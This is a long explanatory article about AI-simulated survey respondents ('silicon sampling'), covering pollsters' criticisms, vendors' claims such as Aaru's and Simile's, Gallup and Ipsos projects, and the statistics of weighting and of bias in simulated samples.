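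Silver Bulletin also applies this test to models that don't use AI. It leaves out "polls" produced by multilevel regression and post-stratification, the technique Gelman's team used in Florida, and calls it extremely misleading to present such estimates as if someone had interviewed large numbers of people in every state or district.

The claim about new data needs a small qualification, because Aaru gives its simulated respondents recent news, including events after the language model's training. The system still has no new information about how people reacted to those events. If a scandal breaks on Monday, a simulation can include it on Tuesday, but its estimate of the response has to be based on how people reacted to earlier scandals.

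Nate Silver, who edited the article, added a comment about young Black men who voted for Trump, a group pollsters find hard to reach. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past votes and other polls, and his own election forecast makes similar inferences. But without new interviews, a model won't detect a shift in the group's opinion.

Silver also argues that as AI makes statistical inference cheaper or better, original data becomes comparatively more valuable. A simulation gives no campaign an advantage if every campaign can buy much the same one. A campaign that has interviewed a representative sample of hard-to-reach voters knows something its rivals don't, and can use AI to learn more from those interviews. Silver would spend money on the interviews first and then hire analysts.

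Silver's argument works where clients need to learn something the model can't already infer. It is persuasive for a close election, where a small private advantage is worth a lot, but less persuasive as a forecast for the whole survey business. A company choosing between two slogans may only want a rough answer, and if a simulation provides one for a fraction of the price, the company will probably buy fewer interviews.

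### Voters who don't fit their profiles

Natalie Jackson, a vice president at the Democratic-leaning polling firm GQR, told Silver Bulletin that politics should stay away from silicon sampling because pollsters are trying to represent "the voice of the people". She gave the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 for both Trump and ballot measures expanding abortion rights.

Such voters are a hard test for a simulation. Suppose 52% of a state's voters choose Trump and 60% vote for abortion rights. The two add up to 112%, so at least 12% of voters must have done both, and as many as 52% could have. A simulation could therefore get both results exactly right and still be badly wrong about how many of these voters there are, or who they are. If it made every Trump persona oppose abortion rights, support for the measure could not exceed 48%, so the simulation would get that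 result wrong too.

Jackson had been making this argument since well before the Axios story. In GQR's *AI is coming for polling, too* (2025), a column she first published in June of that year, she gave the example of Arizonans who voted for both Trump and the Democratic Senate candidate Ruben Gallego. When she asked a developer of AI polls how its algorithms would predict such votes, she got only a vague reference to the algorithm. This was a single conversation, and a model trained on surveys taken since then could have learned that such voters exist, but the same difficulty would arise with the next unusual combination.

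She also expected campaigns to find simulations most tempting in small districts, where pollsters struggle to reach enough people. Those districts have the fewest real polls to check a simulation against. She objected on business grounds too, because if the models draw on published polls, an AI company may be selling a product made partly from its competitors' work.

Some evidence suggests that simulations get the connections between people's traits and their opinions wrong. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), a column by Allen Porter, cites an academic comparison of AI-generated answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. In the simulated answers, 48% of the relationships tested differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of those, or about 15% of the total, pointed in the opposite direction. The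 study appeared in 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, but it tests the right thing for Jackson's purpose.

John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, is more dismissive. "I don't think it's research," he told Silver Bulletin, arguing that pollsters who use it are asking a machine to repeat what they already believe. He had heard at industry meetings that early experiments could not make simulated respondents as racist, sexist or generally negative as real ones.

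Hagner was reporting other people's results, but the problem is plausible, since developers train chatbots to be polite and avoid offensive statements. It would matter a lot to a campaign, because a simulated focus group might respond mildly to a candidate whom real voters would dislike intensely, perhaps for reasons they wouldn't be proud of. The problem is also hard to reconcile with Hagner's first complaint, because an experienced pollster already believes that voters can be nasty, and the simulation doesn't reflect that.

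### Bots and bogus respondents

Courtney Kennedy's May interview for Pew Research Center, which links to the essay, is closer to a reply. Kennedy says that Pew interviews only real people and has tested silicon sampling "for experimental learning only". She gives scientific objections, including that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement, but her main argument would hold even if a simulation were accurate. She argues that leaders learn from polls what hardships people face and what they want done, and that leaders may misunderstand what is happening if everyone assumes that AI has the answer.

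The scientific objections are less settled than the principle that a simulation is not a poll. Kennedy's mention of stereotyping suggests that simulations make groups too different from one another, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) later reported exaggerated differences between groups in Pew's own test. McKown-Dawson had read the academic research as showing the opposite, that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans is too small. The direction of the error may well depend on the model and the method.

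Kennedy separates silicon sampling from two threats to real surveys, AI bots and bogus respondents. Bots mainly threaten opt-in surveys, which anyone can sign up to take. She imagines someone with five bot accounts who takes 200 surveys a day at $1 each and makes $30,000 a month. That figure is right only if each account takes 200 surveys a day; if the five accounts take 200 in total, it is $6,000. A cheat would make much less from Pew, which chooses home addresses at random, recruits by post and allows each person one account. Its panel members take fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so using AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month.

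Bogus respondents, real people who rush through surveys for the reward, tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. This distorts estimates of rare beliefs far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose 3% of a sample answers this way. If 45% of the genuine respondents approve of the president, the poll will show about 47%, a small error. If 1% of them hold some extreme belief, the poll will show about 4%. This fits Kennedy's observation that opt-in polls can do well on presidential approval but have produced false results on rare beliefs and behaviours. News organisations had to retract some of those results.

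The distinction affects how 50+1 can enforce its rule. A company that sells simulated respondents knows that nobody answered and can say so, while a pollster whose survey has attracted bots may believe that people did. An aggregator can identify simulated results by reading the methodology and ban them, but it has to trust the pollster's checks to catch bots, and Silver Bulletin reports conflicting evidence on how well those checks work. McKown-Dawson thinks undetectable bots could end online polling, but he adds that replacing the remaining human respondents with ChatGPT would not be the remedy.

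Pew's comparison favors the expensive method, which Pew itself uses. But Kennedy concedes that random recruitment alone isn't enough, and that some recent election polls that used it were far off because of poor weighting.

### Where pollsters accept AI

These critics mostly don't object to AI in other parts of a survey. In rules updated in July, Pew Research Center (2026) forbids its researchers to create or model "synthetic public opinion" but lets them use AI to write analysis code and to categorize answers that people give in their own words. Pew promises to describe any meaningful use of this kind in its reports. In the column, Jackson also welcomes AI for categorizing answers, which can otherwise take many hours, and for prompting online respondents to expand on vague ones.

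In *How AI Can Help Fix Polling* (Campaigns & Elections, 27 May 2026), one of the few columns to cite the essay directly, Johannes Lang agrees that AI will never replace asking people, but thinks ordinary polls ask them too little. In one poll, two-thirds of Americans gave priority to low gas prices during the war with Iran, and the same share thought it important to stop Iran getting nuclear weapons. A yes-or-no question doesn't show which they would give up. Lang wants pollsters to collect long answers and have AI digest them.

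That depends on AI reading the answers correctly. Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* gives some grounds for caution. In summer 2025 the firm had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sort 1,166 answers from Texans about what was going well in their public schools into the 45 categories its own staff had used. The model's coding differed from the human coding by at least one category in 71% of the answers. It put "sports" under food and nourishment, and "Jesus Christ" under administrators and political leadership.

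This was a strict test, since a single extra category counted as a mismatch, and the model is now well over a year old. Other pollsters reported about 75% agreement at a conference that year. Current models would very likely do better. Even a poor result is much easier to correct than a poor simulation, because the original answers still exist and a person can reread them.

Pollsters have also begun to use AI to interview people. YouGov's *Your Why Is Missing* (2026) uses the words "real people" to advertise AI-led interviews. A BBC story republished by BusinessGhana describes a French firm, Naratis, that uses four AI agents in each interview. One talks to the respondent, while the others check whether the answer is relevant, whether it needs a follow-up and whether the respondent is a fraud. Bruno Jeanbart, who runs French polling company OpinionWay, accepts AI interviewers but told the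 BBC that his firm "would never publish an opinion poll based on AI-generated data".

An AI interviewer can still distort a survey. The BBC story suggests that people may be franker with a machine about sensitive subjects, but Fintan Smith of the research start-up Convergent Opinion told Key that some refuse to talk to one at all. Their refusals could add to the nonresponse bias that polls already risk, though pollsters at least have some experience with that problem.

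Of these pollsters, Gallup has gone furthest toward using simulated responses. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with the start-up Simile that was under way months before the Axios story. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews, which the partners used to build AI agents. Gallup is testing how quickly the agents' accuracy declines as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews get older. It thinks the agents could help test questions before a real survey. It says it will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates or present them as human responses.

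### The speakers' interests

Nearly all of these people have a stake in surveys of humans. Jackson and Hagner sell them. 50+1 and Silver Bulletin need real polls to average, and 50+1 charges for full access to its data. Morris has closer ties than most. He wrote *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), a critical report on silicon sampling, for the survey company Verasight, which also collected the answers for a national poll he published in February 2026.

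Some large polling companies that are wary of simulated respondents also use or sell them. Ipsos keeps AI-generated respondents out of its political surveys but experiments with "synthetic people" in market research, according to the BBC story. YouGov sells digital twins through a product called Parallax, which checks their answers against those of real consumers. YouGov's chief executive, Stephan Shakespeare, says the company was right to be sceptical of synthetic data "used without proper grounding". A company that offers its own simulations gains from warning clients about those of its rivals.

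These interests hardly affect the argument that a simulation has no respondents, because readers can judge that without trusting the speaker. They matter more for claims about accuracy, including those in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, because Verasight sells human surveys and chose how to run the comparison.

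## What the companies selling simulated respondents say

Aaru, Simile, Gallup and Ipsos do not seem to have answered Weatherby and Recht by name. Most of the industry's case comes from remarks its founders made in sales interviews or in comments on the Axios story. Echo Group, the only company in the field that clearly replied to the essay, agreed with it.

The companies also disagree about whether simulations will replace polls. Aaru's founders think they will, while Ben Warner of Electric Twin thinks the two serve different purposes.

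### Aaru's case for replacing polls

Cameron Fink founded Aaru in March 2024 with Ned Koh and John Kessler. Later that year Fink predicted that "no traditional poll will exist by the time the next general election occurs". There were still plenty of polls for the November 2026 midterms. Silver Bulletin acknowledges that Fink may have meant the 2028 presidential election, but expects the prediction to fail then too.

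Fink also says that Aaru is "significantly faster and cheaper than traditional polling, and still more accurate". Nobody seriously disputes the speed or the cost. Koh told the business broadcaster CNBC that it is hard to tell a client that Aaru will be "more accurate at predicting human behavior than you", even when the client talks to its customers directly. In Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate races, the polls were more accurate.

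Aaru has outlined how it made the predictions in Semafor's *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (2024). It used census and other demographic data to create a thousand or more agents for each battleground state, each with hundreds of personality traits. It gave the agents news up to midnight on the Sunday before the election, asked whom they would vote for, and ran the simulation several times.

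An operator can also ask an agent to explain its answer, which Semafor counts as an advantage over a purely numerical model. One agent, playing a divorced woman in a Colorado suburb, explained that it had switched from Trump to Harris because of Trump's approach to social media and online privacy, which would be an unusual reason for a real voter. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the vote, so the explanation is not evidence of why anybody switched.

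By June 2026 Aaru was putting more emphasis on behaviour. Roytburg's (2026) Fortune profile of Koh, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, describes agents built from credit card histories and food-delivery orders as well as demographic records. Koh says Aaru trains and tests its models on what it calls "outcomes", such as purchases and election results, while competitors train theirs on surveys.

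The reason, in Koh's words, is that "people lie". They understate how much they drink. People taking GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic may not have told their own families, so Koh doubts they will tell a researcher. Others answer honestly but misjudge what they will do, such as how often they will use a new gym membership. A model trained to reproduce survey answers will at best reproduce these errors too, while a model trained on purchases might avoid them. Koh's main example is a survey of wealthy families by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, in which Aaru's simulated respondents reportedly matched heirs' actual behavior more closely than the real respondents did.

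The industry's best argument is probably that if a simulation predicts sales better than a survey does, it is more useful to a company trying to forecast sales, even though nobody answered any questions. Weatherby and Recht say polling data has value only as a summary of what people believe, but a drinks company deciding whether to launch a still tea cares mostly about what people will buy. Aaru advised Spindrift on that decision, and Spindrift launched one.

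But the argument doesn't apply to the maternal health study. Heartland Forward reported how many Americans trust nurses and how many think maternal mortality is a serious problem, and credit card records can't be used to check either figure. A ballot measure would provide a result to test against for a few policy questions, but for most opinion questions the only available check is to ask people, and Koh thinks people give unreliable answers.

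Aaru's sales method has a similar problem. Koh tells prospective clients, "Do not trust us," and invites them to hand over an old survey, which Aaru reruns without seeing the results. This is a sensible offer, but if the simulation matches the survey, it has matched something Koh considers biased, and if it doesn't, Aaru can say the survey was wrong. The client also needs data on what people actually did to tell which is closer to the truth.

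Koh concedes that Aaru tried to simulate individual public figures, including Trump and Jerome Powell, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and could not predict what they would do even with decades of their public statements. This doesn't necessarily mean it can't simulate a population, because errors about individuals can cancel out over thousands of people. But they cancel only if they fall in different directions, and a model that misjudges one rural Republican may well misjudge others in the same way.

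### The claim to be free of bias

The boldest claim for Aaru predates the essay. In the two-page summary of the maternal health study, Heartland Forward claimed that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, avoids bias, tired respondents and interviewer influence.

The claim about fatigue is fair. Real people get bored in long surveys and start answering carelessly, whereas an operator can put each question to a fresh copy of the same persona. The claim about interviewers is also literally true, since people sometimes adjust their answers to suit the interviewer and a simulation has none. But the operator still has to write a prompt, and Jamie Cummins's work suggests that such choices can change the results a great deal.

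The companies' claim about bias is wrong. Silver Bulletin calls it "frankly preposterous", because a simulation has its own separate biases. Roytburg cites a Cornell-led study that questioned thousands of simulated respondents from four language models. The respondents gave "flattened" portraits of marginalised groups, describing them as outsiders see them. In Pew's test, Smith found that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal when they were not.

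The last of these errors can be mistaken for precision. 50+1 notes that simulated respondents tend to cluster around one answer more tightly than real people do, which produces high bias and low variance. A pollster who runs the same simulation five times may get nearly the same figure each time, even though all five are wrong by about the same amount.

Koh's own argument also contradicts the claim. He says that competitors who train their agents on surveys take on all of the surveys' bias, so he evidently accepts that a simulation can be biased. He argues that Aaru's is less biased because behaviour is more objective than talk. That may be right for some questions, but records of behaviour leave people out too. Someone who pays in cash and cooks at home barely appears in card histories and delivery orders, and such people are probably older and poorer than average. Koh did not tell Roytburg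 how Aaru's system works or how it reduces partisanship, so outsiders can't judge how well it corrects for these missing people.

### Electric Twin's case for a separate tool

Warner makes a more modest case. He told Silver Bulletin, for its article on the Axios story, that research methods are like a toolbox that used to hold a hammer and a screwdriver and now also has a saw. He said it is a mistake to expect the new tool to work like the old ones or to replace them.

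Asked whether other data would predict a vote better than asking people whom they will vote for, Warner said "I would probably say no", but he thought Electric Twin's system would be useful for modelling turnout. The distinction is reasonable, because people generally know which candidate they prefer, but many who say they will vote don't end up voting, so pollsters already use other information to estimate turnout. Like Koh, Warner expects simulation to do best where people are poor judges of their own future behaviour.

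Most academic tests of silicon sampling have been discouraging. Warner replies that a failed academic attempt shows only that the academics' system doesn't work, and that a complex system with a lot of time and money behind it might work. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each simulated respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which this approach reproduced survey results more accurately than the method in a recent academic paper.

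Averaging predictions helps less when their errors are correlated. If each of k predictions has a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). For ten predictions with a typical error of 5 points each, the average has a typical error of about 1.6 points if the errors are unrelated and about 4.5 points if the correlation is 0.8. In the second case, adding more models would hardly reduce the error.

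Electric Twin could measure this correlation from its past work, and publishing it would be useful. The correlation may be worryingly high, since every model in the study that 50+1 cited overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity.

Warner's point about academics is logically sound. McKown-Dawson of Silver Bulletin has some sympathy for it because academics aren't especially good at forecasting elections either, and people with money at stake tend to do better. But the point gives a client little basis for judging the company's system. Warner chose the paper for the comparison, and a company whose system works has good reason to let someone else test it.

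Electric Twin has since gone some way towards this. It supported a study led by the London School of Economics that compared the company's results with those of seven services that recruit real respondents online. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reported the findings in July. Warner told CMOtech UK that the study had "independent oversight" and was a strong sign that clients can trust the approach for "exploratory and iterative audience research", which is again a limited use. He is also a visiting senior fellow at the LSE, so the oversight was perhaps not fully independent.

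His co-founder, Alex Cooper, told Digiday that a simulated audience can be "tens of thousands of times faster" than a human survey and arguably a thousand times cheaper. The speed figure is plausible, since a two-week survey made 20,000 times faster would take about a minute.

At that price, the realistic alternative to a simulation is often no research. A newspaper won't commission a survey to choose between two names for a newsletter, and an editor's guess may well be worse than a simulated audience's. The essay and the pollsters' replies contain little argument against this kind of use.

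The trouble is that people tend to use a cheap tool in place of an expensive one, whatever its maker recommends. EY, a partner of Aaru, describes an earlier project in which Heartland Forward simulated attitudes to AI in 20 states. EY presents this as a success, "replacing months of traditional polling with days of simulation". Semafor pointed out in 2024 that Aaru only has to be no worse than polls to win customers from them.

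### When to call in real people

Some academics have proposed combining simulated and human respondents. In *Using AI for Political Polling*, a commentary for Harvard's Ash Center that predates the essay, Berger, Schneier and colleagues note that response rates have collapsed, while AI agents "always pick up the phone". They expect agents to complete most future surveys and to call for human respondents on the questions where the model is least certain.

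They acknowledge an early failure. When they put survey questions to agents running on GPT-3.5, one of the first models behind ChatGPT, the answers on abortion and the Supreme Court were fairly close to real ones. On Ukraine, the liberal agents mostly opposed American intervention, comparing it to the Iraq war, and the conservative agents supported it, which was the reverse of real opinion. The model's training data ended in September 2021, but people had answered the question after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

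Berger and colleagues would fix this by letting each agent read the news before it answers, as Aaru does. That would surely have helped, but the example is also a problem for their larger plan, which depends on the model detecting when it is likely to be wrong. They say the agents' answers were close to what most political experts would have expected at the start of the decade. When an error looks that reasonable, neither the software nor the person checking it has an obvious reason to call in human respondents.

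Joseph Wright, co-founder of a simulation start-up called Semilattice, has a simpler answer to the question of trust. Wright told Key that companies will have to keep proving themselves until simulations become as normal as the weather forecast, which people trust because "when it says it'll rain, it mostly does". (He also regrets the word "synthetic", since it suggests fakery.)

Weather forecasters earned that trust in a setting where anyone can check a forecast against the next day's weather. Simulated forecasts of elections or sales can also eventually be compared with the actual results, but checking a simulated figure for trust in nurses requires paying for a real survey, which wipes out most of the client's saving.

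### Agreement from inside the trade

Echo Group's *Public Opinion Requires the Public* (2026) came out on 15 April, nine days after the essay, and names both of the essay's authors. Echo Group accepts their main point, that it is wrong to present a result as what the public thinks if no people were involved. Reversing the essay's phrase about the messy part of polling, it writes that "human beings are not the messy part of the process to engineer away." It complains that "too much of this industry" is willing to overlook this.

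Echo Group agrees with only part of the essay. It calls polling imperfect because it is expensive and many people don't respond, but it leaves out the essay's argument that weighting already turns a poll into the output of a model. It also concedes that simulations "may have a place". The post ends by calling simulated opinion "a hallucination", which overstates the case, since a simulation can accurately predict what people would say.

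Echo Group would rather use AI to hear from more people. It points out that people now discuss with AI decisions and doubts they might never mention in a focus group or on the phone. These would at least be real opinions, but people who confide in a chatbot aren't a random sample of the public, and most didn't do so to take part in a survey. A pollster would have to weight the material heavily and get people's consent, which makes this approach seem about as difficult as ordinary polling.

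### The established survey companies

Some large survey companies are adopting simulated respondents, mostly with more caution than the start-ups. The most closely described example is Gallup's partnership with Simile, which bases each agent on in-depth interviews with a member of Gallup's panel and that person's answers to ordinary survey questions. To answer a new question, the agent draws on whatever the person said that seems relevant. Gallup calls a collection of agents on one topic an "agent bank", and the bank's combined answers are supposed to approximate those of a random sample.

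Marlar and Ritter, who announced the work for Gallup in May or early June 2026, report that the early results were close enough to human answers to justify continuing, particularly on questions near the interview topics. They call simulation "an evolution" of the statistical models that researchers have long used to predict votes and purchases, but acknowledge that the technology could "erode public trust". Weatherby and Recht gave much the same warning in their essay two months earlier, but Marlar and Ritter do not mention the essay, and the partnership predates it.

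Gallup keeps agents out of its published estimates and says it will consider broader uses only if the evidence supports them. Simile's website, however, advertises a platform "anchored in" Gallup's panel, next to testimonials from clients such as the drinks company Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. Businesses can therefore already buy simulations that carry Gallup's name while Gallup is still working out where they fail.

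Simile says it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale", according to Gizmodo, and its stated goal is to model all eight billion people on earth. It makes digital twins from chat-style interviews and then adds data on what people buy and do. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

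Simile claims accuracy of 85% to 99%. Such figures mean little without a definition of accuracy and a baseline for comparison. If 90% of customers would answer yes to a question, a program that always answered yes would be correct for 90% of them.

Before the essay was published, Ipsos announced a similar project with the Politics and Social Change Lab at Stanford University. The partners are building digital twins of people in KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's online panel in the United States, and plan to expand to other countries. Ipsos says the work is for "market and public opinion research", a broader use than any Gallup has promised. For now, though, Ipsos keeps AI-generated respondents out of its political surveys. In the announcement, it promises speed, lower costs and a rigorous check on whether the twins work.

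Both projects grew out of a 2024 paper on simulating 1,000 people, which Gallup cites as the pioneering research behind Simile's method. Its first author was Joon Park, now Simile's chief executive, and Robb Willer, who directs the Stanford lab, was a co-author. If Gallup's agents and Ipsos's twins one day agree with each other, clients should therefore be slow to treat that as two independent findings. The shared origin doesn't make the method bad, and Willer's group may have improved on it since.

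Qualtrics, which mainly sells software for running surveys, announced in March 2026 that clients could combine synthetic and human panels on one platform, according to 50+1. Clients will therefore largely decide whether to present the results as public opinion. That seems riskier than Gallup's approach, given what happened when Heartland Forward wrote its own press release.

YouGov, which sells simulated respondents, gives the frankest warning about them. It says that digital twins used alone cannot reliably track shifts in public opinion or provide a margin of error, and "risk producing misleading insights". YouGov uses this warning to advertise its own product, Parallax, but the warning is correct and would apply to most of YouGov's rivals.

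| Company | What it builds | Main stated use | Offered as public opinion polling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaru | Agents from demographic and behavioural data | Predicting what customers and voters will do | Yes, in the maternal health study |
| Electric Twin | Simulated audiences using clients' data | Exploratory audience research | No; Warner calls it a separate tool |
| Simile | Digital twins from interviews and behavioural data | Testing products and brands | No; it sells mainly to businesses |
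| Gallup, with Simile | Agent banks from panel interviews | Designing and testing surveys | No |
| Ipsos, with Stanford | Digital twins of panel members | Market and public opinion research | Possibly later; not in political surveys now |
| Qualtrics | A platform combining synthetic and human panels | Clients' own surveys | Depends on the client |
| YouGov | Digital twins that panel members check | Consumer research | No |

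### The money, and Heartland Forward's next poll

Aaru has raised about $88 million in total. The consulting firm Accenture says it invested in Aaru in March 2025 and planned to integrate Lumen, Aaru's main product for businesses, into its own marketing services. In December 2025 Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though Roytburg explains that some investors bought in at a lower price. Aaru's annual recurring revenue was still under $10 million, so the headline valuation was more than 100 times its revenue.

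Simile has since overtaken it. After its $100 million round in February 2026, led by Index Ventures, Simile raised another $200 million in July at a $2 billion valuation. Dina names Greenoaks as the lead investor. The second round came nearly four months after the essay, so the criticism doesn't appear to have put off investors. Simile's clients are mostly businesses with private questions, while the essay was about what happens when simulated answers reach the public.

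Heartland Forward went back to surveying people for the same maternal health campaign. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that a firm run by Kellyanne Conway, Trump's former campaign manager, questioned 1,001 registered voters. The story was published on 31 July, the day after news of Simile's second round, and gives the sample size, dates and margin of error at the end. Axios did not report why Heartland Forward had changed its method, and the decision may have had nothing to do with the criticism.

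The survey found that 77% of voters thought maternal health in America needed to improve, and 86% thought so after the pollster told them some facts about deaths in childbirth. Nearly eight in ten said they would be more likely to support a candidate who championed reform. The survey questioned real people, so Weatherby and Recht's objection that nobody was asked would not apply. Koh could still object to the figure on candidate support, because voters often say an issue will affect their vote and then choose the candidate they would have chosen anyway.

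## Whether ordinary polls are already models

Defenders of silicon sampling respond to the complaint that nobody answered the questions by saying that pollsters don't simply count people's answers either. Aaron Brown, a hedge fund risk manager, put this most bluntly on 14 April in RealClearMarkets' *For Investors Trying to Price Risk, AI Polling Is Long Overdue* (2026). He calls ordinary polls "a model masquerading as measurement" because so few people now respond and pollsters weight the answers so heavily to compensate. He doesn't mention the Times essay and seems to be answering Silver Bulletin, since he repeats its example of a college-educated persona in Utah earning $70,000 a year.

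Berger and colleagues, who expect AI agents to complete most future surveys, made a milder version of the argument in 2024. They wrote that computers already fill in the gaps in today's surveys, so anyone uneasy about that future should be about as uneasy about current surveys.

Weatherby and Recht partly concede in their essay that ordinary polls are already models, and Recht is more explicit in an accompanying post, *Unreal Is Here* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026). He argues that silicon sampling appeals to pollsters because "polls already rely heavily on simulation methods", so dropping the expensive interviews seems the logical next step. In his account, a published figure is the pollster's estimate of the percentage of yeses in the population, given the sample and the pollster's own beliefs. Recht meant this as a criticism of polling, but Brown could have described polls the same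 way.

Some statisticians think the two professors are too hard on surveys, and the disagreement predates the essay. *No, an election forecast that’s 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replied to an earlier article of theirs. The writer accepted that errors not due to chance are a real problem, but still concluded that "surveys are pretty good".

### How much of a poll is modelling

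The fullest case that polls have become models is *All polls are models now*, by Morris, who refuses to count simulations as polls. Morris published it in September 2026, after a run of bad misses in primary elections. It was not a reply to the Times essay.

Morris places polls on a spectrum. At one end, pollsters choose people so carefully that the sample matches the population without adjustment. At the other end, they interview whoever is easy to reach, such as shoppers at a grocery store, and use statistics to make the results resemble the population. Nobody has relied on careful selection alone for decades, and Emil Hurja was already adjusting polls in the 1920s. Falling response rates have since pushed nearly every pollster towards modelling. Even Pew, which spends heavily on recruiting people at random, weights its panel by a dozen variables.

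Morris estimates that modelling makes up "at least 50% or 60%" of a modern poll, but says these numbers are guesses. He suggests measuring the share by comparing a poll's error before and after weighting. That method would give a negative share for any poll that weighting made less accurate, so the percentage probably shouldn't be taken literally.

Morris's evidence from particular polls is much firmer. Between May and July 2026, his own surveys gave Democrats an average lead of 7.1 points on which party people would support for Congress. He recalculated the lead from the same interviews, changing only his assumptions about how many Americans belong to each party. The lead was 7.9 points with newer figures for party membership, 8.7 when he counted independents who lean towards a party as members, and 9.2 when he matched a finer five-way breakdown. He considers all four choices defensible.

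A larger example comes from Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, where the final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points and she lost by about 1. Morris reweighted one pollster's interviews to match the people who usually vote in August primaries, which cut the error in the poll's margin from about 24 points to about 10. He did this after the election, when it was easier to see which adjustment would help, but the result still suggests that much of the error came from how the pollster weighted its interviews rather than whom it reached.

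The defenders are right that a pollster's assumptions can change a poll's result, sometimes by a lot. Nate Cohn's 2016 test showed the same thing on a smaller scale.

### What weighting can change

The essay imagines a pollster whose sample is 80% Republican and 20% Democratic, and this example can show how much those assumptions determine the result. Suppose the sample has 1,000 people, and 30% of the Republicans and 70% of the Democrats favour some policy. The pollster believes the country is evenly split between the two parties, so each Republican counts as 0.625 of a person (50% divided by 80%) and each Democrat as 2.5 (50% divided by 20%).

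| | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| In favour | 240 | 140 | 380 (38%) |
| Weight per person | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| People after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| In favour after weighting | 150 | 350 | 500 (50%) |

Weighting raises support from 38% to 50%, but it also makes the result less precise because 200 Democrats now account for half of it. Pollsters describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. The usual formula is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 1,000² / 1,562.5, or 640. The margin of error therefore rises from about 3.1 points to 3.9.

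The pollster's belief about the country only sets the weights, although the 12-point change it made looks like strong evidence for Brown. If 50% of the Republicans had favoured the policy instead of 30%, the same weights would have given 60%. With the original answers, assuming that the country is 55% Democratic would give 52%. No assumption about the split between the parties can take the result below 30% or above 70%, because those are the levels of support among the Republicans and Democrats interviewed. To get 80%, the pollster would have to change the answers, as the Public Sentiment Institute did in Florida.

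Weighting can also fail badly. Verasight points out that it gives more influence to the members of an underrepresented group who responded, and they may be unlike the members who didn't. Suppose the 30% figure for Republicans is right, but 70% of the Democrats interviewed favour the policy, compared with only 50% of all Democrats. True support is then 40%, so the raw result of 38% was nearly right and the weighted result of 50% is 10 points too high.

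Pollsters can't tell from the sample alone that this has happened. According to Morris, Pew found in 2018 that even the best adjustment it tried removed only about 30% of the original bias. At that rate, a six-point bias would still be about four points after weighting.

### Fifty thousand simulated respondents

If true support is 50%, a company that simulates the public with a language model whose answers average 56% will be wrong by six points. With 50,000 simulated respondents, it could still report a margin of error of only 0.4 points.

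Generating more simulated respondents hardly reduces the error. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a paper on numerical estimates by language models, gives the average squared error of a result as b² + σ²/N, where b is the bias, σ is the spread of individual answers and N is the number of answers. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is about evenly split, σ is about 50 points. If the bias is six points, the typical error is 6.4 points with 500 simulated respondents and 6.0 with 50,000. With a random sample of real people, for whom b is zero, the same increase would reduce the typical error from 2.2 points to 0.2.

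Heartland Forward made the opposite claim in its summary of the maternal health study. It said that pollsters sample a "small dataset" to understand a larger population, and that Aaru's method is to "expand that dataset dramatically" by simulating thousands of people. The algebra shows that this is mistaken, because Aaru had increased only the number of answers from its model.

A larger simulated sample can mislead readers more than a small one. With 100 simulated respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and the range around 56% would include the true figure. Once the company generates more than about 270 respondents, the margin falls below six points and the range will usually exclude the true figure.

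Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turned this problem into a way of grading models. They asked language models survey questions that real people had already answered. They then looked for the largest number of simulated answers a researcher could use before the stated range missed the real average too often. After a correction for the width of the ranges, this number is roughly how many real respondents the model is worth.

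On Pew's opinion questions, GPT-4o, the best of the eight models tested, provided about as much information as a random sample of about 58 people, which would have a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may well score higher. A company could run this test on its current system and publish the result, which would be much more informative than the size of its simulated sample.

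Cameron Fink of Aaru told Semafor after the 2024 election that he was happy enough with his company's results because they were "within margin of error". That phrase means very little for a simulation, because the company chooses how many times to run its model and can widen the margin by running it fewer times.

An ordinary poll's margin of error also leaves out bias, but it does estimate how far the result would probably have moved if chance had picked different members of the public. A simulation's margin can't estimate this because no people are sampled.

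### Why several simulations don't average out

Polls sometimes correct one another when averaged, and a reader might hope that several companies' simulations would too. Before New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary in September, one poll showed Chris Pappas leading by 13 points and another showed him leading by 56. He won by 32. Both polls were badly wrong, but in opposite directions, so their average of 34.5 was close to the result.

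Simulations are more likely than polls to err in the same direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), which 50+1 cited in support of its ban, found that all nine models it compared overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two models' predictions were well above 80%. Internet access did not consistently help.

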